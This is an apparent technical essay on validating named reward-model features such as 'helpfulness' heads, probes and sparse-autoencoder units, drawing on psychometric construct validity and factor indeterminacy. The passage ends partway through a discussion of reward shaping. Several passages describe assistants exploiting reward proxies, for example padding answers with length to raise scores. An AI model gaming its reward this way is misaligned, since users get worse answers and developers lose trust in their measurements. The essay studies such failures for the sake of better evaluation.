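# Validating that learned reward features measure the concepts humans intend

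## Reward models, learned features and what it means to measure a concept

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer, as a substitute for a person's judgment. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant drafts several answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, anything that raises the score without improving the answer will tend to become more common in the assistant's output.

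A single number does not show why an answer scored well, so researchers have looked for parts of the network that track recognisable qualities, and have given those parts names such as "helpfulness", "safety" or "honesty". Giving a part such a name implies that it measures that quality. Psychologists have argued over claims of this kind for decades, because a questionnaire titled "anxiety" also needs evidence that its scores reflect anxiety. They call a quality like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, a construct.

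### How comparisons become a score

The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the standard objective as

$$\min \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13;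 if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the network's weights so as to make the average loss small.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero, and a 4 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. The loss also does not depend on why annotators preferred an answer. If they mostly picked the longer answer, whether because it contained more or because it only looked more thorough, a network can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

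The network itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a reward head, a linear layer with one output. The network processes the prompt and the answer together, and its internal state at the last token is a list of numbers $h$ (4,096 of them in a typical model with eight billion parameters). The head multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

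$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The constant $b$ cancels out of every comparison, so $w$ is the only parameter of the head that affects the result. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, Nadaf (2026) treats $w$ as the axis along which to analyse everything else. These networks rescale the state just before the head, so the formula is exact only if $h$ means the state after rescaling.

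The score does not change when $h$ moves at right angles to $w$. With 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $w$, and the final state may carry plenty of information about an answer's honesty or tone in those directions without affecting the reward.

### Heads, probes and dictionary units

Attribute heads have the most explicit names. They are separate outputs of a reward model's final layer, and developers fit each one to human or machine ratings of a single quality. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used eight datasets to build ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 such heads, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty, safety and code readability. They froze a Llama-3 8B network already trained on comparisons and fitted only the last layer, using linear regression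 to minimise the squared distance between its outputs and the ratings.

A second small network then combines the 19 outputs, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. It computes these weights from the prompt alone, so safety can count for a lot when the request is dangerous and for little when it is a maths problem. Before this step, Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads correlated highly with the verbosity head. They therefore subtracted from each head a multiple of the verbosity output, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on one reference dataset. This correction depends on how well the verbosity head measures verbosity, and it may not hold for answers unlike those in the reference data.

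Once a head has a name, other people use it under that name. In one experiment, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used pairs of ArmoRM heads, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, to supply the preferences for training a small Llama model, then graded the outcome with five ArmoRM heads. Three of the five had not been used in training, which is a sensible precaution. Still, this design could not have revealed whether the honesty head measured something other than honesty, because the preferences and the grades both came from heads of the same network.

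A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from the internal state of an already trained network. A linear probe and an ArmoRM head have the same mathematical form, the product $v \cdot h$ of a direction $v$ and the internal state $h$. They differ in that the head's output contributes to the reward model's final score, while adding a probe leaves the score unchanged.

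A method closely related to the probe takes pairs of answers that contrast in some quality and derives a direction from the difference between their internal states. Nadaf did this for six concepts and computed the cosine between each direction and $w$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On a Skywork reward model with a single output, the cosine was 0.323 for verbosity and 0.290 for helpfulness. Confidence and hedging, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, both had positive cosines, at 0.261 and 0.245. Perhaps all six directions share some component that has little to do with their labels. The cosines alone cannot show whether they do, but they are a reason to check the labels before relying on them.

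Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i + c$$

The number $f_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ on the text in question, and for nearly all units it is zero; $c$ is a constant offset. Training tunes the dictionary so that the sum stays close to $h$, and names come afterwards, usually from someone inspecting the texts on which a unit is active. Substituting this sum into the formula for the reward gives Nadaf's decomposition:

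$$r \approx \sum_i f_i \, (w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot c + b$$

Each unit adds to the score its activation times the alignment of its direction with $w$. A unit with activation 3 and alignment 0.2 adds 0.6, but if its alignment were 0 it would add nothing, even if its name fits well. The alignment is a fixed property of the unit, so a researcher can list it for the whole dictionary without running any text through the network.

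The decomposition is approximate because the dictionary does not fully reproduce $h$. The missing part, $e$, contributes $w \cdot e$ to the reward, so an SAE with a small overall error can still lose much of the reward if the error lies along $w$. If the dictionary describes an earlier layer, $w \cdot d_i$ measures only a feature's direct contribution to the reward and misses its effects through later layers, which transform the state before it reaches the head. Nadaf built the decomposition into the library but left the experiment on a trained SAE to future work, including whether a small set of units accounts for most of the reward.

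### A "helpfulness" feature that may respond to length

A reward model feature labelled "helpfulness", whether an attribute head, a probe or an SAE unit, may also respond to length. The vocabulary for describing this kind of problem entered machine learning through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that many harms from algorithms arise when engineers confuse a concept with the quantity they compute for it. One of their examples is a family of American healthcare models that were meant to identify the patients with the greatest need for care but instead predicted the cost of care. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. They made up only 18% of the patients that one such model selected for extra help.

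Others have since applied the same ideas to language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used them to study benchmarks and found that the "capabilities" standard factor models extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviewed studies that give personality tests and moral dilemmas to chatbots. In both cases the language model takes the test, whereas with a reward feature the network is the measuring instrument and the answer is what it measures.

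People can't observe helpfulness directly, only indicators of it, such as an annotator's rating from 0 to 4, a user who stops asking because the problem has gone away, or the output of the feature itself. The annotator's rating is still only an indicator, even though developers fit the feature to it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, warned against treating such ratings as the truth. In their example, a psychiatrist's ratings of "compulsive rigidity" serve as the standard for a new test. Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist explains that the man was easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That observation may be no better a sample of rigidity than a test that counts dots in a drawing. Similarly, an annotator may find a long answer helpful because it looks thorough, and a feature that predicts the annotator's ratings perfectly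 will reproduce that mistake.

Jacobs and Wallach use two questions from political science to separate reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?"). Within reliability, Lin distinguishes the stability of a score when someone repeats the same test, its consistency across differently worded versions, and the agreement among several indicators of one concept. Repeating the same test on a reward feature reveals almost nothing, since a fixed network gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding. Repetition becomes informative when something changes that should not matter, such as the wording of the answer or the random seed of the training run.

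High reliability does not help if the feature repeatedly measures the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues imagine a score that owes 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. If those figures are shares of variance, the score has no noise, and length and helpfulness are unrelated in the answers being scored, then reliability is perfect. Yet the feature correlates at only 0.63 with helpfulness and at 0.77 with length. In a second set of answers, where helpfulness and length correlate at 0.5, the same feature's correlation with helpfulness rises to 0.84. A test on held-out data from the second set would make the feature look rather good, even though the feature itself has not improved.

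Psychometrics distinguishes two ways a measure can fail to measure its intended concept. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, uses "construct-irrelevant" for variance that comes from something other than the concept, and length in a helpfulness score is a clear candidate. A measure can also underrepresent the concept by leaving out part of it, as when a helpfulness feature responds to a clear layout and a willing tone but hardly at all to whether the advice works. Messick adds that people can reasonably dispute what is irrelevant. For example, skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader "mathematical power". Likewise, some answers are longer because they contain the step the user needed, so a helpfulness feature with no correlation to length would also be suspicious.

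### What would make the name valid

Psychometricians do not agree on what validity is, and the disagreement affects which experiments on a reward feature count as evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a concept gets its meaning from the laws it appears in, which together form a "nomological network". The network links the concept to other concepts and, at some points, to things people can observe. In their example, a test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.50 with sweating palms when students hear that they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the rival idea that it measures academic ambition. No single result is decisive, but together they support interpreting the test as a measure of proneness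 to anxiety, because a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern, including which correlations are weak.

A developer who followed this account would write down a network of expected relations for helpfulness before looking at any data. Correct instructions should score above incorrect ones of the same length, relevant answers should score above fluent answers to a different question, and padding should not change the score. The results then give a degree of support, which can sometimes be quantified. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The same arithmetic would apply to helpfulness and length only if the developer defined helpfulness as independent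 of length.

Their account also allows a feature to become more trustworthy than the labels it was trained on. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the human sense of hot and cold, then used them to correct that sense once they proved more regular. Similarly, a helpfulness head that disagrees with an annotator is not necessarily wrong, but it would need a long record of successful predictions before anyone should side with it. The network of laws around "helpfulness" is also sparse compared with the one around temperature. When few laws constrain a concept, many different quantities can satisfy them, and factor indeterminacy is an exact mathematical form of this problem.

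Messick argued at length in 1989, and again in 1995, that validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on them, rather than a property of the test itself. The evidence can concern the test's content, the processes behind the responses, the internal structure of the scores, how far they generalise across groups and settings (which includes measurement invariance), their relations to outside variables, and the consequences of using them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, goes through this list and says that practitioners are most familiar with just one item, the prediction of outside criteria.

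On this view, each use of a helpfulness feature needs its own argument, so it makes no sense to certify the feature once and for all. Training an assistant against the feature requires a much stronger argument than using it to sort a few drafts from one assistant, and citing it to an auditor as the reason for a score requires a different argument again. The consequences of using the feature also count as evidence. If assistants trained on it start to pad their answers, that is evidence against reading its scores as helpfulness. Messick distinguishes harms caused by a faulty measure from harms caused by an accurate one, and treats the latter as a matter of policy. The account's weakness seems to be that it sets no fixed standard, so a determined developer can always assemble some argument for some use.

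Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score. This definition suits neural networks unusually well because, unlike with a person taking an exam, a researcher can edit an answer to make it more helpful at the same length, rerun the network, and trace what changed inside it.

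The definition is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because it requires the concept to exist. Length exists, but it is much less clear whether helpfulness is a single property of a text or a loose bundle of accuracy, completeness and tone whose mix depends on who is asking. The definition is too easy to satisfy in another way, because it requires the concept to affect the score but allows other properties to affect it too. The feature that depends 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length would pass, since changes in helpfulness do cause changes in its score. Ruling out such contamination still requires something like Cronbach and Meehl's blanks, the quantities with which the score should *not* correlate. Later psychometricians arranged such predictions in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

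The accounts lead to different conclusions about a feature that simply counts words, in a setting where longer answers happen to be better. A network of expected relations would expose the problem only if someone had included a prediction about padding. Under Messick's view, the feature's scores might be defensible for choosing among ordinary drafts but not for training, where an assistant can add words without being more helpful. On the causal account, the feature fails as soon as an edit improves an answer without changing its length or its score.

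### What a name claims

Much of the confusion about learned features comes from treating different claims as one. Calling a feature "helpfulness" may mean that its value rises and falls with the helpfulness of the text. It may mean that the reward model relies on helpfulness, through this feature, when it computes the score. Or it may mean that the feature matches the concept of helpfulness that the designers, the annotators or the users had in mind. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

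A probe may predict helpfulness ratings very accurately from the final state along a direction at right angles to $w$, but moving the state along that direction does not change the reward. Similarly, an ArmoRM head may measure safety well but have little effect on the score for a prompt where the weighting network gives safety almost no weight. A researcher can detect both cases by reading the weights, but the weights do not always show how much a component affects the reward. Nadaf used the linear formula to calculate how much each of 64 components of a reward model contributed to the score, then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected answer and recorded how far the score moved. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 on the Skywork model and −0.03 on ArmoRM. These averages come from one pair of answers for each of three qualities, and the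 components were layers of the network rather than named features, so the exact values mean little. They still show that a component with a large term in the sum does not necessarily have a large effect on the score.

Studying a network's weights cannot establish that people agree on the intended concept. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on ratings from 200 annotators in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4, which followed different instructions. Wang and colleagues kept the heads separate because of these differences. Even if each head tracks its own ratings faithfully and the reward model uses both, a user who wants blunt, short answers could find that neither measures what they consider helpful. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence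 that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Jacobs and Wallach call such concepts contested, with fairness as their main example, and ask only that whoever builds the measure state which understanding it is supposed to capture. For most reward features, the closest thing to such a statement is the rating instructions that the annotators received.

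## Theory: factor indeterminacy and the limits of a good fit

Ratings collected under such instructions are only one kind of indicator of helpfulness. Even when several indicators agree and the model fits them perfectly, inferring that they share a source, and that the source is helpfulness, goes well beyond the data. This follows from the mathematics of such inferences, which psychologists have worked on since 1904, when Charles Spearman began using them to argue for a general factor of intelligence.

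### The common factor model

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the model as

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a list of $p$ indicators, and $\xi$ is a shorter list of $m$ unobserved common factors. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings, numbers showing how strongly each indicator depends on each factor. The residuals $\varepsilon$, one per indicator, contain everything else. By convention, the indicators and factors have mean 0 and variance 1. The factors are uncorrelated with the residuals and, in the simplest version, the residuals are uncorrelated with one another. If there is only one factor, an indicator's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings.

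Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, explains common factors using the example of house fires. Fires that attract more fire engines also do more damage, but the engines do not cause the damage. The size of the fire explains both, and among fires of the same size the correlation disappears. A common factor explains correlations in the same way, except that nobody has measured it.

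Researchers can still test the model. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) gives an example in which four test items load on one factor at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two items should then correlate at 0.48 and the last two at 0.20. Four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the model can fail. If it succeeds, the researcher learns that a single variable *could* account for all the correlations.

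With two or more factors, even the loadings are ambiguous. Suppose that one indicator loads on two uncorrelated factors at 0.8 and 0, and another at 0.6 and 0.6. Their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first pair of loadings to 0.566 and −0.566 and the second pair to 0.849 and 0, but the correlation is still 0.48. The second indicator is now the pure measure of one factor, instead of the first. No data on these indicators' correlations can favour either description. Analysts usually pick a rotation in which each indicator loads on few factors, a criterion that Louis Thurstone called simple structure. Steiger complains that the question of why one should expect simple structure was forgotten.

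### Building a second factor

A single factor cannot be rotated, and only its sign is free. But even if a researcher knows every loading exactly, many different variables can be the factor. The mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed this out in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book on intelligence. The factor is not uniquely determined because there are only $p$ indicators but $p + 1$ unobserved quantities (the factor and one residual for each indicator).

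The construction starts from the best linear estimate of the factor, $\hat\xi$, a weighted sum of the indicators. A researcher can work out the weights from the loadings and correlations without ever seeing the factor. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the factor and this estimate. The variance of $\hat\xi$ is then $\rho^2$, which is less than 1, so $\hat\xi$ varies too little to be the factor itself. To make up the difference, take any variable $s$ that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with every indicator. A column of random numbers will do. Then define

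$$\xi' = \hat\xi + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

The variance of $\xi'$ is $\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2) = 1$, as the model requires. Its correlation with each indicator equals that indicator's loading, because $\hat\xi$ already has the right covariance with the indicators and $s$ adds nothing to it. The new residuals, $x_j - \lambda_j \xi'$, are uncorrelated with $\xi'$ and with each other. So $\xi'$ satisfies every condition of the model, although part of it is noise that has no connection to the indicators.

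Reversing the sign of $s$ gives another factor that satisfies the model equally well:

$$\xi'' = \hat\xi - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

The two share $\hat\xi$ and differ in everything else, so their correlation is

$$\gamma = \rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$$

No two admissible factors can have a correlation lower than $\gamma$, since all of them contain $\hat\xi$ and the remaining parts can at worst be exact opposites. The psychometrician Louis Guttman published this minimum in 1955. In Johnson's four-item example, $\rho$ is 0.86 and $\gamma$ is 0.48, so one factor can account for as little as 23% of the variance of another. The choice of $s$ also affects how the ability appears to be distributed among people. For the same test results, the distribution looks symmetric if $s$ follows a bell curve, but a small group appears to have exceptional ability if $s$ is strongly skewed.

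Only more or better indicators raise $\rho$. More test-takers, or more rated answers in the case of reward models, make the estimated loadings more precise, but the construction works even when the loadings are known exactly.

### Three, twelve and 27 indicators

The case of equal loadings shows how many indicators it takes. If all $p$ indicators load at $\lambda$, the best estimate is proportional to their sum. The factor contributes $p^2\lambda^2$ to the variance of the sum and the residuals contribute $p(1-\lambda^2)$, so the factor's share is

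$$\rho^2 = \frac{p\lambda^2}{1+(p-1)\lambda^2}$$

If each indicator has a loading of 0.5, any two indicators correlate at 0.25. With three indicators, $\rho^2 = 0.75/1.5 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, so two uncorrelated variables can both be the common factor of the same three indicators. With 12 indicators, $\rho^2 = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$. With 27, the values are 0.9 and 0.8. Reaching 0.99 and 0.98 takes 297 indicators.

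According to *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023), an estimate should share at least 50% of its variance with the factor, and 80% or 90% would be a more reasonable standard. At 50%, two admissible factors can be uncorrelated, so that minimum is hard to defend if the factor is to be given a name. Higher loadings make these standards much easier to meet. Three indicators with loadings of 0.8 give a shared variance ($\rho^2$) of 0.84.

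### The loadings do not supply the name

Researchers usually name a factor after what the indicators with the highest loadings have in common. But $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same loadings, so researchers would give them the same name even when they are uncorrelated. Peeters concludes that the meaning of a factor does not strictly follow from the model's parameters. With few indicators, a label like "helpfulness" therefore depends on knowledge from outside the model, such as how the annotators understood their instructions.

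A good fit does not even show that the items share a single cause. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele discusses the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that seems to measure one thing by the usual criteria. If its items were imperfect readings of one underlying satisfaction, their associations with later events should follow from their loadings. Among 12,998 American adults, those who scored high on "I am satisfied with my life" had 0.72 times the risk of dying over the next four years. For "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the figure was 0.98. A formal test strongly rejected the hypothesis of a single cause ($p \approx 10^{-11}$). VanderWeele concludes that the scale's total summarizes several things, not that the scale is useless.

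Two distinct factors can also look like one if they affect each other. VanderWeele gives the example of anxiety and depression. There is evidence that each contributes to the other, and after they have done so for a while, a single survey may show only one factor. Something similar seems possible with ratings of answers. An annotator who decides that an answer is accurate may then find it clearer, and the two ratings would move together even though accuracy and clarity are different properties.

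A good fit can also suggest two variables when there is only one. VanderWeele simulated six indicators of one variable, three of which could not fall below about the average and three of which could not rise above it. The one-factor model fitted badly and a two-factor model fitted well ($p = 0.88$). If some rating questions only distinguish among good answers and others only among bad ones, a developer could find separate "helpfulness" and "unhelpfulness" factors in the same way.

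### Uncertainty or non-uniqueness

Psychometricians have disagreed about what the alternative factors mean. Peeters traces the main positions to David Bartholomew, who wrote on the subject in the 1980s, and Michael Maraun, whose 1996 article set off a published exchange.

For Bartholomew, there is one factor, the indicators leave us uncertain of its value, and we should report that uncertainty. Suppose that the best estimate for some answer is 1, based on three indicators with loadings of 0.5. If the variables are normally distributed, the factor's value has a variance of 0.5 around the estimate, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. On this view, $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are two possible values inside an error bar.

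Maraun replied that this assumes what is in question, because the model's equations are the only criterion for being a common factor, and infinitely many variables meet them. On his view, then, there is no single factor whose value is uncertain, and to speak of *the* factor is to add ideas about hidden causes that the equations do not contain. Peeters accepts that the uncertainty is worth reporting but largely sides with Maraun, because the best estimate violates the model's conditions and the alternatives to it remain.

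Both sides accept the same formula for the unexplained variance, $1-\rho^2$, so no calculation can settle their disagreement. The answer seems to depend on where the concept comes from. If a developer defines helpfulness independently of the ratings, for example as whether the user's problem got solved, then the ratings are uncertain evidence about something definite, and Bartholomew's reading is natural. If helpfulness is just whatever the ratings have in common, Maraun has the better argument.

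McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, was impatient with the debate and challenged anyone who thinks that the alternatives cause trouble in practice to show how to obtain them from real measurements. McDonald knew of no investigator who claimed to have found even one observable cause that turned out to be a common factor, let alone two. The challenge is fair in psychology, but it may be easier to meet for text, because software can compute thousands of properties of an answer, and two of them might well correlate equally with every rating but only weakly with each other.

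### Do more indicators solve the problem?

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of indicators grows without limit, provided that the number of factors stays finite, each factor keeps a fixed share of the indicators, and the indicators' loadings do not shrink towards zero relative to their residual noise. All the admissible factors then converge on the best estimate, whether or not the variables are normally distributed. Peeters concludes that the model may be unsuited to ordinary questionnaires but well suited to data with thousands of variables.

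This is an old defence, and Steiger called it circular in 1994, because saying that endless further indicators would settle the factor assumes we already know which ones are indicators of the *same* factor. Mulaik and McDonald (1978) showed in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* that one infinite series of added variables can fit the one-factor model together with the original variables and determine its factor uniquely, while a different infinite series does the same for a different factor. If there are three original indicators and each loads at 0.5, the two factors could even be uncorrelated. For example, one team might extend its three helpfulness ratings with checks on whether the advice worked, and another with ratings of warmth, and both could see a perfect fit at every step while determining different factors.

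McDonald answers that the researcher must first describe a domain of possible items and then treat the actual items as a selection from it. The description defines the concept, and the factor is what the items in the domain have in common. Some domains are too small to treat as infinite. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, though Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough. McDonald also reports Guttman's 1953 guess that 10 to 15 variables would be close enough to infinity. That looks optimistic at loadings of 0.5, where 15 indicators give a $\gamma$ of only 0.67.

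Even a clearly described domain does not protect against a nuisance that affects every indicator. Let $H$ be an answer's helpfulness and $L$ its length, both with variance 1 and uncorrelated, and suppose that every rating follows

$$x_j = 0.3\,H + 0.4\,L + \varepsilon_j$$

Any two ratings then correlate at 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, as in the one-factor example with loadings of 0.5. The one-factor model fits perfectly, and its factor can be $0.6H + 0.8L$, which gives more weight to length than to helpfulness. The table gives the best estimate's correlation with helpfulness and with length.

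| Indicators | Guttman's minimum γ | Correlation with helpfulness | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 27 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Adding ratings improves the measurement of helpfulness slightly, but only up to 0.60, and the factor always measures length better. Meanwhile $\gamma$ rises to 1, which a developer could easily find reassuring. The factor does become unique in the limit, but it is the wrong factor. A large set of ratings offers no protection if they all share the problem, as most of ArmoRM's heads did with verbosity.

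Adding a few indicators that length does not affect, such as ratings of answers that an editor has trimmed to the same size, can help more than adding hundreds like the old ones. Suppose these new ratings equal $0.5H$ plus noise. They correlate at 0.25 among themselves, as the old ratings do, but a new rating and an old one correlate at only 0.15. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, so a one-factor model no longer fits. The developer then needs two factors and has to choose a rotation, which requires knowing in advance which ratings length does not affect.

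### What carries over to probes and dictionary units

A probe's score $v \cdot h$ is a fixed calculation from the network's internal state, so factor indeterminacy does not make it indeterminate. In Steiger's terms, the score is a component, which is built entirely from observed variables, whereas a common factor always includes something beyond them. The same is true of a sparse-autoencoder unit's activation for a given trained dictionary, though another training run may produce a different dictionary.

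A probe can predict labels perfectly without perfectly measuring the concept behind them. For example, if three annotators' ratings each load on the concept at 0.5, a probe that perfectly predicts their average correlates with the concept at only 0.71. It has the same correlation with another candidate concept that is uncorrelated with the first. To separate the two candidates, the developer needs other evidence about the concept. Improving the probe would not help, because it already reproduces the average rating, including any nuisance variation.

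Peeters's theorem does not close this gap, even though the 4,096 entries of an internal state could be treated as indicators. Nobody chose these entries to indicate helpfulness. They respond to grammar, topic, language and much else, so a model with a few factors and nearly independent residuals may not fit them at all. If it did fit, the theorem would guarantee that one can recover the factors that the entries share, but not that any of those factors was the one behind the annotators' ratings.

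### What comparisons leave open

Training a reward model on comparisons also leaves some things undetermined, even with unlimited data. One is the zero point of the scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, states that if a chain of comparisons connects all the items, one linear constraint, such as requiring the scores to add up to zero, is enough to give a unique solution. Preference data compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt needs its own constraint. A network that shares its weights across prompts will give each prompt's scores some overall level, but the comparisons do not determine that level. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly concludes that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

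Adding a constant to a reward model's scores on one prompt can ruin a validity study. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, and independent judges rate the helpfulness of each pair as 1 and 3. A reward model that gives the same scores correlates perfectly with the judges. If we add 10 to both of its scores on the second prompt, every predicted preference stays the same, but the correlation over the four answers drops to 0.20. Researchers should therefore compute such correlations within prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing predictions on held-out comparisons instead.

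Judgements of single answers can supply the missing level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer's quality has an unknown average and spread. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the averages, or the common scale of the averages and spreads. Adding two anchors per answer, which are the probabilities that its quality exceeds two fixed thresholds, makes the solution unique. For example, if quality follows a bell curve and an answer has an 84% probability of exceeding 1 and a 16% probability of exceeding 3, its average must be 2 and its spread 1. Attribute heads fitted to ratings, like those of ArmoRM, get their level more simply, from the rating scale.

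A more troubling ambiguity concerns the reasons for a choice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an annotator's choice depends on the difference in reward between two answers, on how much attention the annotator pays to that difference, and on a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. On the logit scale, which turns a probability into the log of its odds, the model is

$$\ell = \beta\,(v_1 - v_2) + \eta$$

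where $\beta$ is attention, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rewards and $\eta$ is the default. Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, so that $\ell = 1$. With full attention ($\beta = 1$), the longer answer may be better by 1, with no default at work. It may be no better at all, with a default of 1. It may even be *worse* by 1, with a default of 2. The same is true for any set of rewards one cares to propose, because some set of defaults will always make up the difference. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind cannot choose between these explanations. Only an assumption or an experiment that separates the default from the reward can do so.

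Pooling annotators who disagree also hides how their preferences are distributed. Suppose that half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish two opposed camps from a population with no camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports that when annotators differ, identifying the distribution of their preferences requires rankings of three or more answers. For a standard ranking model, the conditions in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* imply that rankings of six answers can identify two types of annotator in nearly all cases, but cannot uniquely identify four.

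### One reward, many sets of features

Suppose now that developers have solved all these problems and know the reward function exactly. They still cannot read off its features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \varphi$, then any invertible matrix $A$ gives another set of features and weights with the same total:

$$w \cdot \varphi = w' \cdot \varphi', \qquad \varphi' = A\varphi, \quad w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w$$

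A reward equal to helpfulness plus 0.2 times length, $H + 0.2L$, can be divided into features in several ways. If the features are $H$ and $L$, their weights are 1 and 0.2. If they are $H + 0.2L$ and $L$, the weights are 1 and 0. If they are $H - L$ and $L$, the weights are 1 and 1.2. All three versions assign the same score to every possible answer, so the statement that a reward model "gives length a weight of 0.2" has a definite meaning only once the other feature is specified. ArmoRM's verbosity correction mixed features in this way, and a later stage that could set the weights freely could undo it.

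Once the features are fixed, the weights are much easier to determine. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that choices determine the weights, up to a common scale, as long as the compared answers differ in enough independent ways. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 also fixes the scale. The condition would fail if, for example, differences in helpfulness were always proportional to differences in length, and no number of comparisons could then separate the weight on length from the weight on helpfulness.

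Data from many people do not remove the freedom to mix features. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a model in which all users share one set of features and each user has a personal list of weights. Without further constraints, the shared features can be mixed and each user's weights adjusted to match, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) multiplies the shared features by the weights and interprets only the resulting directions in the reward model's embedding space, one for the population and one for each user, rather than the individual features. This approach is sound because mixing the features does not change these directions, but it gives up the named features that made such models attractive.

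### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general way to decide whether an ambiguity is harmful. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, since no learning algorithm can distinguish between them using that data. They then ask whether every function in a group gives the same result in the intended application. If so, the ambiguity is harmless for that application, and there is no need to find the true reward function.

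Their framework concerns agents that act over many steps, where one well-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping. It changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$ by a difference in some "potential" $\Phi$:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + d\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

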